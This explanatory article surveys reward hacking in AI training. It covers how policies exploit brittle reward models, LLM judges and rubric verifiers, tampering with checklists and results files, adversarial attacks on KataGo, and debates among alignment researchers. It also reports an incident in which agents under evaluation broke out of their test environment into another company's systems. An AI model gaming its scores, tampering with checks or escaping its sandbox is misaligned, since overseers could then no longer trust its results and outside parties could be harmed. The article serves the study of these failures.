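# Reward hacking as a consequence of adversarial brittleness in AI overseers

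## Reward hacking and the overseers that score AI models

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model learns during training to get a high score without doing the work the score should measure. When the model is a language model, another AI system usually reads its answers and scores them. That system may score ordinary answers accurately but give full marks to certain odd or empty ones, and training the model to get high scores can lead it to produce those answers. It is hard to determine how much reward hacking this weakness explains, partly because researchers use the term for several different things.

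### Training on a score

After training a language model to imitate text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes an answer to a prompt, and an *overseer* (a person, a program or another model) gives the answer a numerical score. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so over many rounds the policy moves toward whatever the overseer scores highly.

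Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, has the policy answer each prompt several times. It then makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the others in the group. A single scoring error can therefore determine whether the update strengthens or weakens an answer, as Fan and Yoon (2026) point out for medical questions in *MetaRubric*.

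The score is a stand-in for what the designers want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its designers might care how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Checking every training example that way would take too long, so the designers reward something easier to measure, such as the absence of visible dirt on the floor. The score from this easier measure is the *proxy reward*, and the quality the designers care about is the *true reward*. Researchers can't measure the true reward directly in experiments either, so they substitute a stronger measure than the one used in training, such as the verdict of several better judges. This substitute is often called the gold score.

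Developers use two techniques to control how strongly they optimize a policy against the proxy. One is the *KL penalty*, which subtracts more from the score as the policy's outputs drift further from those of the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Outputs that the starting model would almost never have written must score enough higher to offset the penalty. Because the penalty doesn't measure quality, it slows good changes as well as bad ones.

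*Best-of-n sampling* selects among a model's answers without training the model. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the overseer scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The overseer has no influence when n is 1, but if n is 1,000 and the overseer has badly overrated one of the answers, the developer will probably keep that one. Experimenters like the method because they can adjust the strength of the search by changing n.

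### What does the scoring

The first overseers were human raters. They read an answer and grade it, or read two and pick the better one. They can object to faults that nobody listed in advance, but they are slow, and they disagree with each other and with themselves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls human data "high-noise and low-bias".

A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from such human choices to predict how well a person would rate an output. Once trained, it can score any answer without a person. In their survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress how much information is lost when many people's judgments about many qualities are reduced to one number. They also note that easy cues that used to accompany approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can come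 to determine the score.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. Developers can change its grading standard by rewriting the instructions, without new data. When it checks an answer against a reference answer or a list of criteria, researchers call it a *verifier*.

A rubric verifier works from a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria written for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the method to medicine and science. It used a language model to draw up 7 to 20 items per prompt from reference answers and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The verifier marks each item as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the score is the weighted share of desirable items met and undesirable ones avoided.

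A *process reward model* scores each step in a chain of reasoning. It can mark down a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step, while a check of only the final answer would miss that step.

A test script is an ordinary program that runs the policy's code against test cases or compares a final answer in mathematics with the known one. It has no learned judgment to fool, but it checks very little of the policy's work, so a guess and a proof get the same score if they end in the same number.

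AI overseers took over most of the scoring because they cost less than human annotators. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human feedback, estimated the cost of a label at $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a human, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. The textbook's 2026 figures are $1 or more for a piece of human preference data, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and less than $0.01 for AI feedback. The ratio of human to AI cost has therefore grown from about 11 to more than 100.

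The number of answers to grade makes the price difference between human and AI graders decisive. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their policy on 12,519 medical prompts five times each, or about 62,600 visits. If the policy wrote eight answers per visit (a number chosen for illustration), grading the half a million answers would cost about half a million dollars with humans and under five thousand with an AI. The scores are also needed before the next update, and no panel of doctors can grade thousands of answers in that time.

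People still provide some of the feedback. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue, while the textbook states that cheaper alternatives have not completely replaced human data and predicts that larger projects will bring it back in. But where an AI judge does replace the human rater, the policy learns to score well against one model's approximation of what people want, and it inherits that model's blind spots.

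### The boat race

The standard example of reward hacking involves no AI overseer. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing video game. Players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its score averaged 20 percent higher than that of human players.

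DeepMind (2020) later attributed the result to a fault in *reward shaping*, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. The points for targets changed which behaviour was best, so an agent could score well by going in circles.

Amodei and colleagues had set out the term "reward hacking" six months before. In their account the designer writes down an objective that admits some easy solution, one that formally maximizes it and "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". A working definition in the same spirit: reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward flat or lower it. (A stricter formal definition, from mathematical work on the subject, requires the true reward to fall.)

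"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several sources of reward hacking. The agent may see only part of the situation it is rewarded for, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. A more complicated system has more bugs to exploit. A measure that ordinarily tracks success may stop tracking it when an agent optimises it hard, which economists know as Goodhart's law. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies can pour bleach down the drain. Some measures reinforce themselves, as when an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular. An agent that can reach the system that computes its reward may simply alter it. Finally, designers may need a neural network to recognise an abstract concept that the reward depends on, and neural networks are vulnerable to what the paper calls adversarial counterexamples. OpenAI's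 post on the boat race gave the same warning about learned rewards, which could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal.

### Adversarial examples

That warning drew on research into image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied a network that sorts photographs into categories. They worked out which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, then changed every pixel slightly in that direction. In their best-known example, which *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) recounts, they altered a photograph of a panda. It still looks like a panda to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon.

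Their explanation is mostly that many small changes add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, and each pixel shifts by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the sum shifts by εmn. For a photograph, n is very large, so an ε too small to see can still change the sum a lot. Random noise of the same size changes it far less because the effects on different pixels mostly cancel. A developer can therefore test a model on ordinary images, or even noisy ones, for a long time without finding the inputs that break it.

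An *adversarial example*, then, is an input that a search has chosen because the model gets it wrong. Measuring the weakness takes a different kind of accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two side by side. Write L for the size of the model's error on an image x with correct label y. Ordinary training tries to make the average error small:

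$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(x,y)\right]$$

Robust training tries to make small the error on the worst version of each image, where δ ranges over a set S of permitted changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

A model can do very well on ordinary inputs and terribly on adversarial ones. One network for recognising handwritten digits got 99.2% of ordinary test images right but only 6.4% of altered ones. After training on adversarial examples, a network of this kind got more than 89% right against the strongest attacks tested.

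Robustness is harder to achieve on photographs than on digits. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on them. There has been real progress since the work of Mądry and colleagues, whose model got about 46% right under a somewhat different attack.

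These figures can't be used to predict how a language model will behave as a judge of essays, partly because image researchers usually restrict attacks to changes too small to notice, while a policy can write anything, subject to the KL penalty if there is one. According to the 2018 paper, though, an input is adversarial if someone designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is noticeable. Developers also can't expect to spot the dangerous inputs by eye, because humans "cannot always intuit" which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model, according to an introductory brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adversarial brittleness* is the general name for accuracy on ordinary inputs combined with bad failures on inputs that a search can find.

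### Overseer error, specification gaps and tampering

Much of the confusion about reward hacking comes from not stating the standard by which something counts as a mistake. In an example from Fan and Yoon, a patient with a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open) asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The grading checklist requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The policy's answer mentions that guidelines differ across regions, but it contains no questions and no check-up schedule. The judge still marks the location item as met.

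This is *overseer error*, meaning that the overseer gives credit that its own stated standard does not allow. If the item is worth three of the checklist's ten points, the policy gains three points for a question it never asked.

A judge can apply the checklist perfectly and still reward dangerous advice if the checklist has no item on whether the recommended schedule is medically sound. An answer that asks for the patient's location and then advises a check-up every ten years would get full marks. This is a *specification gap*, where the standard leaves out something the designers care about. The boat race is another example. A better judge would not help in either case, because the checklist was applied correctly and the game counted every target accurately.

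Or suppose the policy can run commands on the computer that does the grading. It deletes the location item from the checklist file or writes a perfect score into the results, and its answer stays as useless as before. This is *tampering*, which changes the scoring process itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into interference with the function that computes the reward and interference with the information that the function receives. Swapping the transcript that the judge reads would be the second kind. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests as a typical pattern for coding agents.

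Some hacks are hard to classify. Fan and Yoon attribute the stent case partly to loose wording. If a criterion says "considers the patient's location" where its author meant "asks for the patient's location", a remark about regional differences arguably satisfies it, and the same score for the same answer becomes a specification gap instead of an overseer error. Classifying a hack therefore requires the text of the standard as well as the answer and the score. An answer that includes a sentence assuring the judge that it meets every criterion counts as overseer error if the judge believes it, although it resembles tampering. The checklist, the judge and the results file are all unchanged, and the judge has given credit that the answer doesn't earn under the checklist.

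In the strict sense, adversarial brittleness covers only some overseer errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate verifiers with a panel of three stronger models, using medical answers from a policy that had not yet trained against any of them. In 37.1% of its judgments, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is simply inaccurate, and no search is needed to find its mistakes. Brittleness is the worry with verifiers like GPT-OSS-120B, which look good until something starts optimising against them.

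Authors differ on what counts as "reward hacking". Amodei and colleagues include all three routes, as do Wang and colleagues, who also list "reward gaming", "reward overoptimization" and "specification gaming" as synonyms or near-synonyms. Everitt and colleagues also use "reward hacking" for unintended reward obtained for any reason. They use "tampering" for influence on the reward process, and explicitly exclude gaming a reward function from that term. Mahmoud and colleagues study overseer error, which they call verifier failure, and specification gaps, which they call rubric-design limitations. Their experiments don't involve tampering.

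The choice of boundary affects which problems a proposed remedy can be said to solve. Training a judge to resist adversarial examples might stop it from crediting the policy for the question it never asked, but would not fix a checklist with no item on medical soundness or protect a results file that the policy can edit. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed resistance to adversarial counterexamples among the possible defences, but added that it "can only address a subset of these potential problems".

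## The argument that training finds an overseer's errors, and the replies to it

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed errors in a neural-network overseer as one of several sources of reward hacking. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues named resistance to adversaries as a main problem for safety research, and called for systems that could handle attacks people can plainly see and detect attacks nobody had foreseen. An overseer needs both abilities, because training can make a policy's answers very strange. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, made overseer errors central to an argument against most existing plans for making AI systems safe.

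### From brittle models to reward hacking

The argument starts from the premise that a moderately well-funded attacker can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. Its second premise is that most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on other AI systems, which FAR.AI calls helpers. Some helpers score the main system's outputs during training, which makes them AI overseers. Others test the finished system or inspect its internal workings. If the main system trains on a helper's scores, a high score counts as success even when it comes from exploiting the helper. Exploitation is in that sense part of the training objective, and FAR.AI takes this to explain "the ubiquity of reward hacking".

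A numerical example illustrates the third step. Suppose an answer has true reward r and the overseer's error on it is e, so the answer scores r + e. The learning algorithm raises the average of r + e without measuring r and e separately. If e stays within half a point on a ten-point scale, the policy can raise its score substantially only by writing better answers. But suppose the overseer also gives nine points to an empty phrase whose true reward is one. A policy whose answers have a true reward of seven, and are scored correctly, gains two points by switching to the phrase, while its true reward falls by six.

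Training can find an overseer's errors even if the policy knows nothing about the overseer. FAR.AI says the adversary may be a "relatively stupid" process such as stochastic gradient descent, which slightly adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of examples.

Training has to come across the error before it can reinforce it. If the starting model would write the empty phrase once in a billion answers, and training samples half a million, the policy will almost certainly never produce it. It could still reach the phrase gradually if answers partway toward it also score a little too high. The argument includes no premise about how common such paths are, but there is some evidence that training finds them. According to FAR.AI, reward models gave high scores to gibberish even when developers updated them between rounds of training, and developers needed a KL penalty to keep the policy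 away from it.

FAR.AI rates both the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Ability depends on computing power and access to the helper. An attacker may have only a general idea of how the helper works, be able to submit inputs and see the results, or have the helper's code and parameters. Reinforcement learning gives the policy something close to the second kind of access, since it receives a score for every answer it writes. The ratings below are FAR.AI's subjective judgments.

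| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate work they can't evaluate alone, for instance by having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. It gets the same rating as a plain reward model because the policy still trains on the verdict. An imitation learner copies demonstrations, so no score pushes it toward strange outputs, but its performance is limited to about the human level.

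Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome that limit. A model that imitates people answers hard questions by asking copies of itself smaller ones, and developers then train a new model to imitate the combined result. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that its copies would get wrong, but it has many chances to ask them anyway because it shares its copies' weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

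Auditing tools supply no training signal, but using them still creates some selection pressure. If developers abandon or adjust a training run whenever an audit goes badly, and keep the run that passes, they are selecting for systems that pass. FAR.AI compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set by trying many models on it.

The low rating for imitation holds only if the system can't influence what it has to imitate. One reader of the essay suggested that an imitator acting in the world might install surveillance, or make people more predictable, so that they would be easier to copy. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, replied that training on a fixed set of recordings would penalise this, since the people in the recordings didn't do it. He agreed that the problem could arise if the system got a reward each time it matched what a human labeller chose in the same situation.

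Even if every premise is true, the argument explains only some reward hacking. The CoastRunners agent, for example, exploited a gap in the reward specification without relying on any scoring error.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

FAR.AI's main evidence against the view that brittleness will fade as models improve comes from the board game Go, where programs have been stronger than any human for years. Mistakes by image classifiers are weaker evidence, because a classifier may mistake a panda for a gibbon only because it isn't very good at recognising animals.

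In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the best open-source Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search plays out possible continuations before each move. The team trained an adversary program against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and switching to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning consistently. The adversary could find out which move KataGo would make in any position but had no access to KataGo's parameters.

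The adversary's first trick was to get KataGo to end the game too soon. It secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were lost and given KataGo the win. Under the computer rules in use, those stones stopped the surrounding area from counting as KataGo's territory, so the adversary won. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness. As in the disputes over grading checklists, whether KataGo blundered depends on which rules define a win. The trick won 99% of games against KataGo playing without search, but failed once KataGo searched just 32 positions per move.

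The team programmed KataGo not to pass in such situations and kept training the adversary, which then learned to exploit a weakness that doesn't depend on the scoring rules. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo evaluates the ring as almost impossible to capture, so it plays elsewhere while the adversary slowly surrounds it. KataGo's evaluation changes only when it is too late to save the group.

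FAR.AI reports that this adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo only a little. KataGo is already far above human level when it searches 2,048 positions per move, but the adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. According to Scientific American, human amateurs could beat the attacking programs. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy to beat superhuman programs himself. Without further training, the adversary won about 3% of games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, a higher rate than human professionals achieve against them.

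The result is relevant to overseers because a reward model that stays fixed during training is in the same position as the frozen KataGo. Training against either one reinforces whatever produces a signal of success, which may have little to do with skill at the task. FAR.AI chose Go partly because it expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs are built to avoid losing to an opponent and use search to check their initial evaluations, while most reward models have neither protection.

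It is less clear how far the Go result carries over. The programs in the original study all used convolutional networks, which read the board through small local windows and may have trouble recognising a large ring. But Gleave's group later trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and adversaries still beat it, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. A stronger reason for caution is that the adversary was trained only to beat KataGo, and it needed hundreds of millions of training steps to do so reliably against the stronger versions. A language model trained under a KL penalty searches much closer to where it started.

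### Attempts to defend Go programs, and to measure progress

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack. Gleave's group later tested three defenses for Go programs: switching to a vision transformer, a method from KataGo's developers, and repeated rounds in which an adversary finds an attack and the defender trains against it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how a new adversary beat the program trained in repeated rounds. The adversary induced the program to build a large ring that included bamboo joints, a pattern of stones that is normally safe from being cut, and then threatened to split them.

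One encouraging finding on the same page is that defending against any single attack was quick and easy as long as the attack didn't change. But the researchers could not produce a program that held up when a new adversary could train against it.

Some defences in image research look sound only because their designers tested them badly. In a talk for FAR.AI, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini discussed a defence from a leading computer-security conference. The usual attack, which alters an image in the direction that should increase the model's error, made this model more accurate. Carlini reversed the direction by changing a single character of code, and accuracy fell from 92% on unaltered images to 5% under attack. An overseer that survives a few known attacks may also look robust only because the tests were weak.

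FAR.AI proposed testing whether the problem shrinks as models grow by measuring scaling laws for robustness, which would relate a model's accuracy under attack to its size, data or training compute. Researchers already have such laws for ordinary performance. If robustness improves more slowly than ordinary performance, the gap between them will widen, and if it improves faster, the gap will eventually close. FAR.AI knew of no quantitative laws for robustness in 2023, but a reader soon pointed to one that other researchers had fitted to image networks trained on adversarial examples. Separate image studies suggested that deeper networks and larger datasets improve accuracy under attack, sometimes more than they improve ordinary accuracy.

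On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack has narrowed since 2017. Accuracy under attack has risen by nearly 30 points, while ordinary accuracy was already high and had far less room to rise. Results in 2023 were worse on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The leading method with a mathematical guarantee had a guaranteed accuracy of only 54.6% against one size of invisible change, below the 62% that AlexNet achieved on unaltered photographs in 2012.

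Neither set of figures accounts for attackers that improve at the same time. A reward model could become twice as hard to fool from one generation to the next and still be fooled more often, if the policies it scores became more than twice as good at finding its errors.

FAR.AI also estimated the odds that AI robustness will be solved. It set a low bar, requiring only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It put the chance of meeting that bar at 20% before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), 45% after it, and 35% for never. The 45% figure is based on the money that would go into defence once much of the economy depended on vulnerable systems, and on AI systems doing some of the research. Cryptography is a loose precedent, since codebreakers beat most ciphers for centuries but the cipher standard that the field adopted in 2001 has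 held up so far. However, better machine learning usually helps attackers as well as defenders, and human intelligence hasn't stopped people from falling for extreme manipulation, as some cult members have.

These figures are guesses from March 2023 and aren't derived from data. The important figure for overseers is the sum of the last two, an 80% chance that helpers remain exploitable when developers most need them. FAR.AI therefore put more hope in what it called fault-tolerant alignment, methods that still work when the helper has errors. The first reply is that ordinary training on human feedback is already such a method.

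### Correcting the overseer while training continues

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a public exchange with Gleave. He had in mind online training, in which people keep rating the policy's latest answers and developers keep updating the reward model with those ratings. If the policy finds an answer that the reward model overrates, that answer appears in the next batch people rate. They give it a low rating, the reward model learns from the correction, and the answer no longer earns the policy a high reward.

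So the reward model only has to be accurate, on average, about the answers that the current policy writes. Each batch of ratings makes it safe to optimise a little further before the next batch. Greenblatt argued that brittleness lowers *sample efficiency*, the amount of improvement developers get from each human label, and he saw no further harm from it in this kind of training. He thought sample efficiency was adequate in practice and improving with larger models. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep improving it, because a policy that exploits its reward model's errors is a worse product. The failure should also show up early, because a policy doesn't need to be very intelligent to stumble into it.

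Greenblatt added the condition that the human raters must not be fooled themselves. FAR.AI had raised the same problem, citing a simulated robot that learned to appear to grasp an object without holding it.

Gleave conceded that, for the basic version of training on human feedback, brittleness is a problem of sample efficiency. At worst, the policy would move from one overrated answer to the next, and the result would be useless but probably not very dangerous. He thought, however, that the number of samples needed might grow exponentially, whereas Greenblatt's picture suggested growth closer to linear.

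Suppose 20 features of an answer, such as a confident tone or a made-up citation, can each mislead the reward model. If one correction per feature is enough, people have to supply 20 corrections, which cost $20 at a dollar per label. If the reward model learns nothing general and needs a separate correction for every combination of features, people have to supply 2²⁰, or about a million, which cost about $1 million. Gleave said that if costs grew like that, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

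Gleave had reasons to suspect the bad case. Models that researchers deliberately train on adversarial examples become harder to fool but remain vulnerable, and he saw no reason why the incidental adversarial training that happens during training on feedback would do better. He also thought past success might be misleading. Training on human feedback has mostly brought out abilities that a language model already had from imitating text, which takes little optimisation. Training a model to do something better than any human would take far more, and the policy might find the reward model's errors faster than people could supply new ratings. On tasks that people can't judge at all, they couldn't supply corrections.

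Gleave did suggest that, on such tasks, an overseer could return "I don't know" for inputs unlike anything people have rated, and a scalable oversight method could then handle those cases separately. The overseer would have to recognise unfamiliar inputs instead of scoring them correctly. Gleave thought this was probably easier, though researchers have not solved it either.

The two also discussed direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on human choices without a separate reward model. Greenblatt suggested that anyone worried about reward-model errors should think this removes the problem. Gleave's hunch was that the method only hides the problem, because its derivation starts from the same objective, a learned reward with a KL penalty. He wasn't confident and thought someone should test it.

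The Go experiments partly support both Greenblatt and Gleave. Researchers could easily defend against any fixed attack, which fits Greenblatt's account that each correction works, but a new adversary still beat the repeatedly trained program, as Gleave's account that there is always another error would suggest. However, the test was stricter than Greenblatt's argument requires. The researchers froze the defender and let an adversary train against it for as long as necessary, while in online training the developers stop and collect ratings before the policy has trained that far.

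A better test of the disagreement is how much search each new attack takes after a correction. FAR.AI offers one comparison. An adversary that started untrained needed 0.3% of KataGo's training time to win decisively against the original program and 6% against the patched one, so one repair made the attack take 20 times as much training. If every repair did that, Greenblatt would be right to worry less, but a single comparison can't establish a trend, especially as the first attack was so shallow.

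For language models, Gleave suggested measuring how many extra human labels are needed because of the overseer's brittleness. Developers would train a policy on the current reward model, collect human ratings of its answers and update the reward model. They would then reset the policy to its earlier state and retrain it, repeating the cycle until people approved of the outcome. The final policy would never have been rewarded for the corrected errors. The online-correction reply gains support if the number of extra labels per unit of real improvement stays level or falls as policies become more capable. It loses support if that number rises from round to round, or if policies regularly reach new errors before the next ratings arrive. The reply also fails if raters approve the bad answers, because the new labels would then train the reward model to favor them.

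After the exchange, Gleave said he had moved toward thinking of the problem in terms of sample efficiency. He and Greenblatt still disagreed about whether temporarily rewarding a model for exploiting errors does lasting damage. Gleave thought it might strengthen some part of the model, and that later corrections would then only make that part better at fooling the training process. Greenblatt expected the effects to be mostly harmless.

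### Agents that aim at the grade

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, had already accepted in 2022 that overseers are brittle. He wrote that he was about 95% confident that people would not manage to train a grader secure against an AI system as intelligent as the grader, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent than the system. He drew a different conclusion from this, that researchers should stop designing agents that need such a grader.

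Turner argued against a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them, where the actor's main goal is to get a high evaluation. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, making diamonds is only a means to a high estimate. A plan that makes the grader overestimate serves the actor's goal just as well, and is often easier to find. Developers then have to spend resources on both an actor that searches for the grader's errors and a grader that is meant to have none.

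He illustrated the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. The boy could come to care about whatever she would evaluate as hard work, or about working hard itself. At a young age, he would behave the same way in both cases. As the first boy gets cleverer, he notices quirks in his mother's judgment, such as a crush on the gym teacher that unconsciously makes her favour plans that keep her son near the teacher. Eventually he looks for whatever produces the highest rating, however absurd. The second boy may misjudge how hard he is working, but he has no reason to look for ways to misjudge it.

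Turner thinks an easier task doesn't remove the difficulty. If the actor can choose from a huge range of plans, a grader of plans for planting flowers has the same kinds of weakness as a grader of plans for running a country. If the actor has only a handful of options, the problem mostly disappears. A language model that can write any text is among the worst cases because it has so many options.

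Turner did not direct this criticism at using scores in training. A reward during training strengthens the patterns of thought that led to it, and the resulting agent may or may not care about rewards. For example, an agent that gets a point whenever it touches a diamond could come to want diamonds. This weakens one step in FAR.AI's argument, because a policy can train on a faulty overseer's scores without becoming an agent that searches for the overseer's faults.

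Turner's reply leaves another step of the argument intact, however. If the policy happens to produce an answer that the overseer overrates, gradient descent makes that answer more likely regardless of the policy's goal. The CoastRunners agent presumably had no concept of a score to aim at, yet it still learned to drive its boat in circles. Turner's reply is therefore more relevant to capable agents that can reason about how someone will grade them than to early experiments in which policies came to produce gibberish.

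Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that good values would remove the danger if developers could instil them, but asked how they would do it. Training might just as easily produce a boy who values difficult things that require hard work. He would take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse marks. He wouldn't be trying to fool anyone, but his mother still wouldn't get what she wanted. Shah argued that training can produce a wrong value as readily as a wrong grade, so Turner needed to explain why one risk was so much smaller than the other.

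Shah also doubted that the two kinds of agent were distinct. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It repeatedly proposes changes to a plan, predicts their consequences and keeps the changes that score better on an internal evaluation. Shah thought this looked like an actor optimising against a grader, with the grader now inside the agent. Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line, but answered that an agent's history affects which plans occur to it. An agent rewarded in training for high grades will have learned tricks for dealing with the grader and will readily think of plans to study it, while an agent rewarded for diamonds would seldom think of such plans. Shah replied that in that case the safety comes from the history of rewards, which Turner had mostly left out of his argument.

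Shah seems to have the stronger argument on that last point, at least for AI overseers. If the overseer supplies the rewards, its errors are part of the agent's training history. An agent rewarded for diamonds, and occasionally for convincing pictures of diamonds, might end up valuing either.

An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of agent. Developers could train a policy with an imperfect overseer, then give it new tasks with a different grader and documents describing that grader's particular weakness. If the policy has learned to value the work, the documents should make little difference to its answers, which would favour Turner's claim that training on scores needn't produce an agent that pursues scores. If it has learned to pursue the grade, it should start using the weakness without further training, which would suggest that in practice training on scores does produce such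 an agent. Shah's worry needs another check, because a policy could ignore the weakness and still sincerely do the wrong thing. Its answers would then have low true reward without an inflated score.

### Blaming the objective

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge objects to the word "hacking" and prefers to call the problem reward misspecification. In August 2026 he wrote about the incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In his view, the model in such cases is doing very well what it was trained to do, but the designers wrote an objective that is maximised by behaviour they don't like. When the model finds that maximum, the training process rewards the behaviour and makes it more likely, so the model gets no indication that anybody objects.

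Millidge distinguishes two ways this can happen. Early game-playing agents sometimes learned a bizarre, exact sequence of moves that gave a high score in one game, which he compares to overfitting. He now worries about simple strategies that work across many tasks, such as finding where the answers are and taking them. A verifier that compares final answers gives a stolen answer the same score as one the model worked out. Training may therefore settle on the honest strategy only until it finds a better one. Millidge likens developers' countermeasures to walls around the honest strategy, and there are more ways past them as models explore more widely and take on longer tasks.

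Millidge thinks that replacing a simple verifier with a learned reward model, or adding a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning, should catch many obvious hacks. But the policy then maximises the combined output of these parts, and the combination has its own errors. He accepts that one can describe the policy as an adversary of the reward model, but he regards this as the same old problem of a reward that differs from what people want.

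Millidge also considers training the reward model against the policy, so that both improve together. He expects this to work for a while, but in the long run he thinks the policy will have an advantage in information, because it can keep generating answers and getting a score for each. The reward model, at least in doubtful cases, learns what people want from a limited supply of human judgments, which extra computing power doesn't increase. This is close to Gleave's worry about the number of labels. Millidge accepts that each human judgment might generalise much further than each score does, in which case the overseer could keep up with the policy for a long time.

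His account of the Hugging Face incident is less fatalistic than the theory. As he reads it, some tasks were impossible because files the agents needed were missing, and the agents could discover this almost at once. The verifier couldn't detect that a task was impossible, the agents had no way to report it, and hardly anyone was monitoring them. An ordinary LLM judge would have flagged breaking into another company's systems as wrong if anyone had asked it, but no such judgment affected the score.

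One of his remedies is to let an agent appeal when a task can't be done, with evidence that a separate verifier can check. The agent states the probability that its appeal will succeed, and the training process scores that number with a rule such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the appeal fails, an agent that stated 90% receives a penalty of 0.81, and one that stated 20% receives 0.04. An agent minimizes its average penalty by stating its honest estimate, so it gains nothing by claiming that every hard task is impossible.

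Misspecification in Millidge's sense covers both overseer errors and specification gaps. That is fair from the policy's side, since exploiting either one earns reward. Developers need to distinguish them because they require different repairs. To do so, they can have a much more accurate judge regrade the policy's answers under the same written standard. Answers that lose credit exploited the original overseer's errors, and bad answers that keep it exploited gaps in the standard. If most hacked answers kept their credit, the evidence would favour Millidge's emphasis on the objective over FAR.AI's emphasis on brittle models. Experiments with medical rubrics have made comparisons of this kind.

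His long-run forecast is harder to test than his explanation of the Hugging Face case. The forecast would gain support if, with the amount of training held constant, each improvement in the overseer delayed new hacks for less time than the one before. To test the explanation, developers could give agents matched sets of possible and impossible tasks, with and without a working channel for appeals. If hacking fell close to zero whenever the task was possible or the agents could appeal, much of the problem would lie in how developers set up the tasks, and a more robust overseer would do little about that part. If hacking stayed common on tasks that the agents could have solved honestly, a missing file would be a poor explanation.

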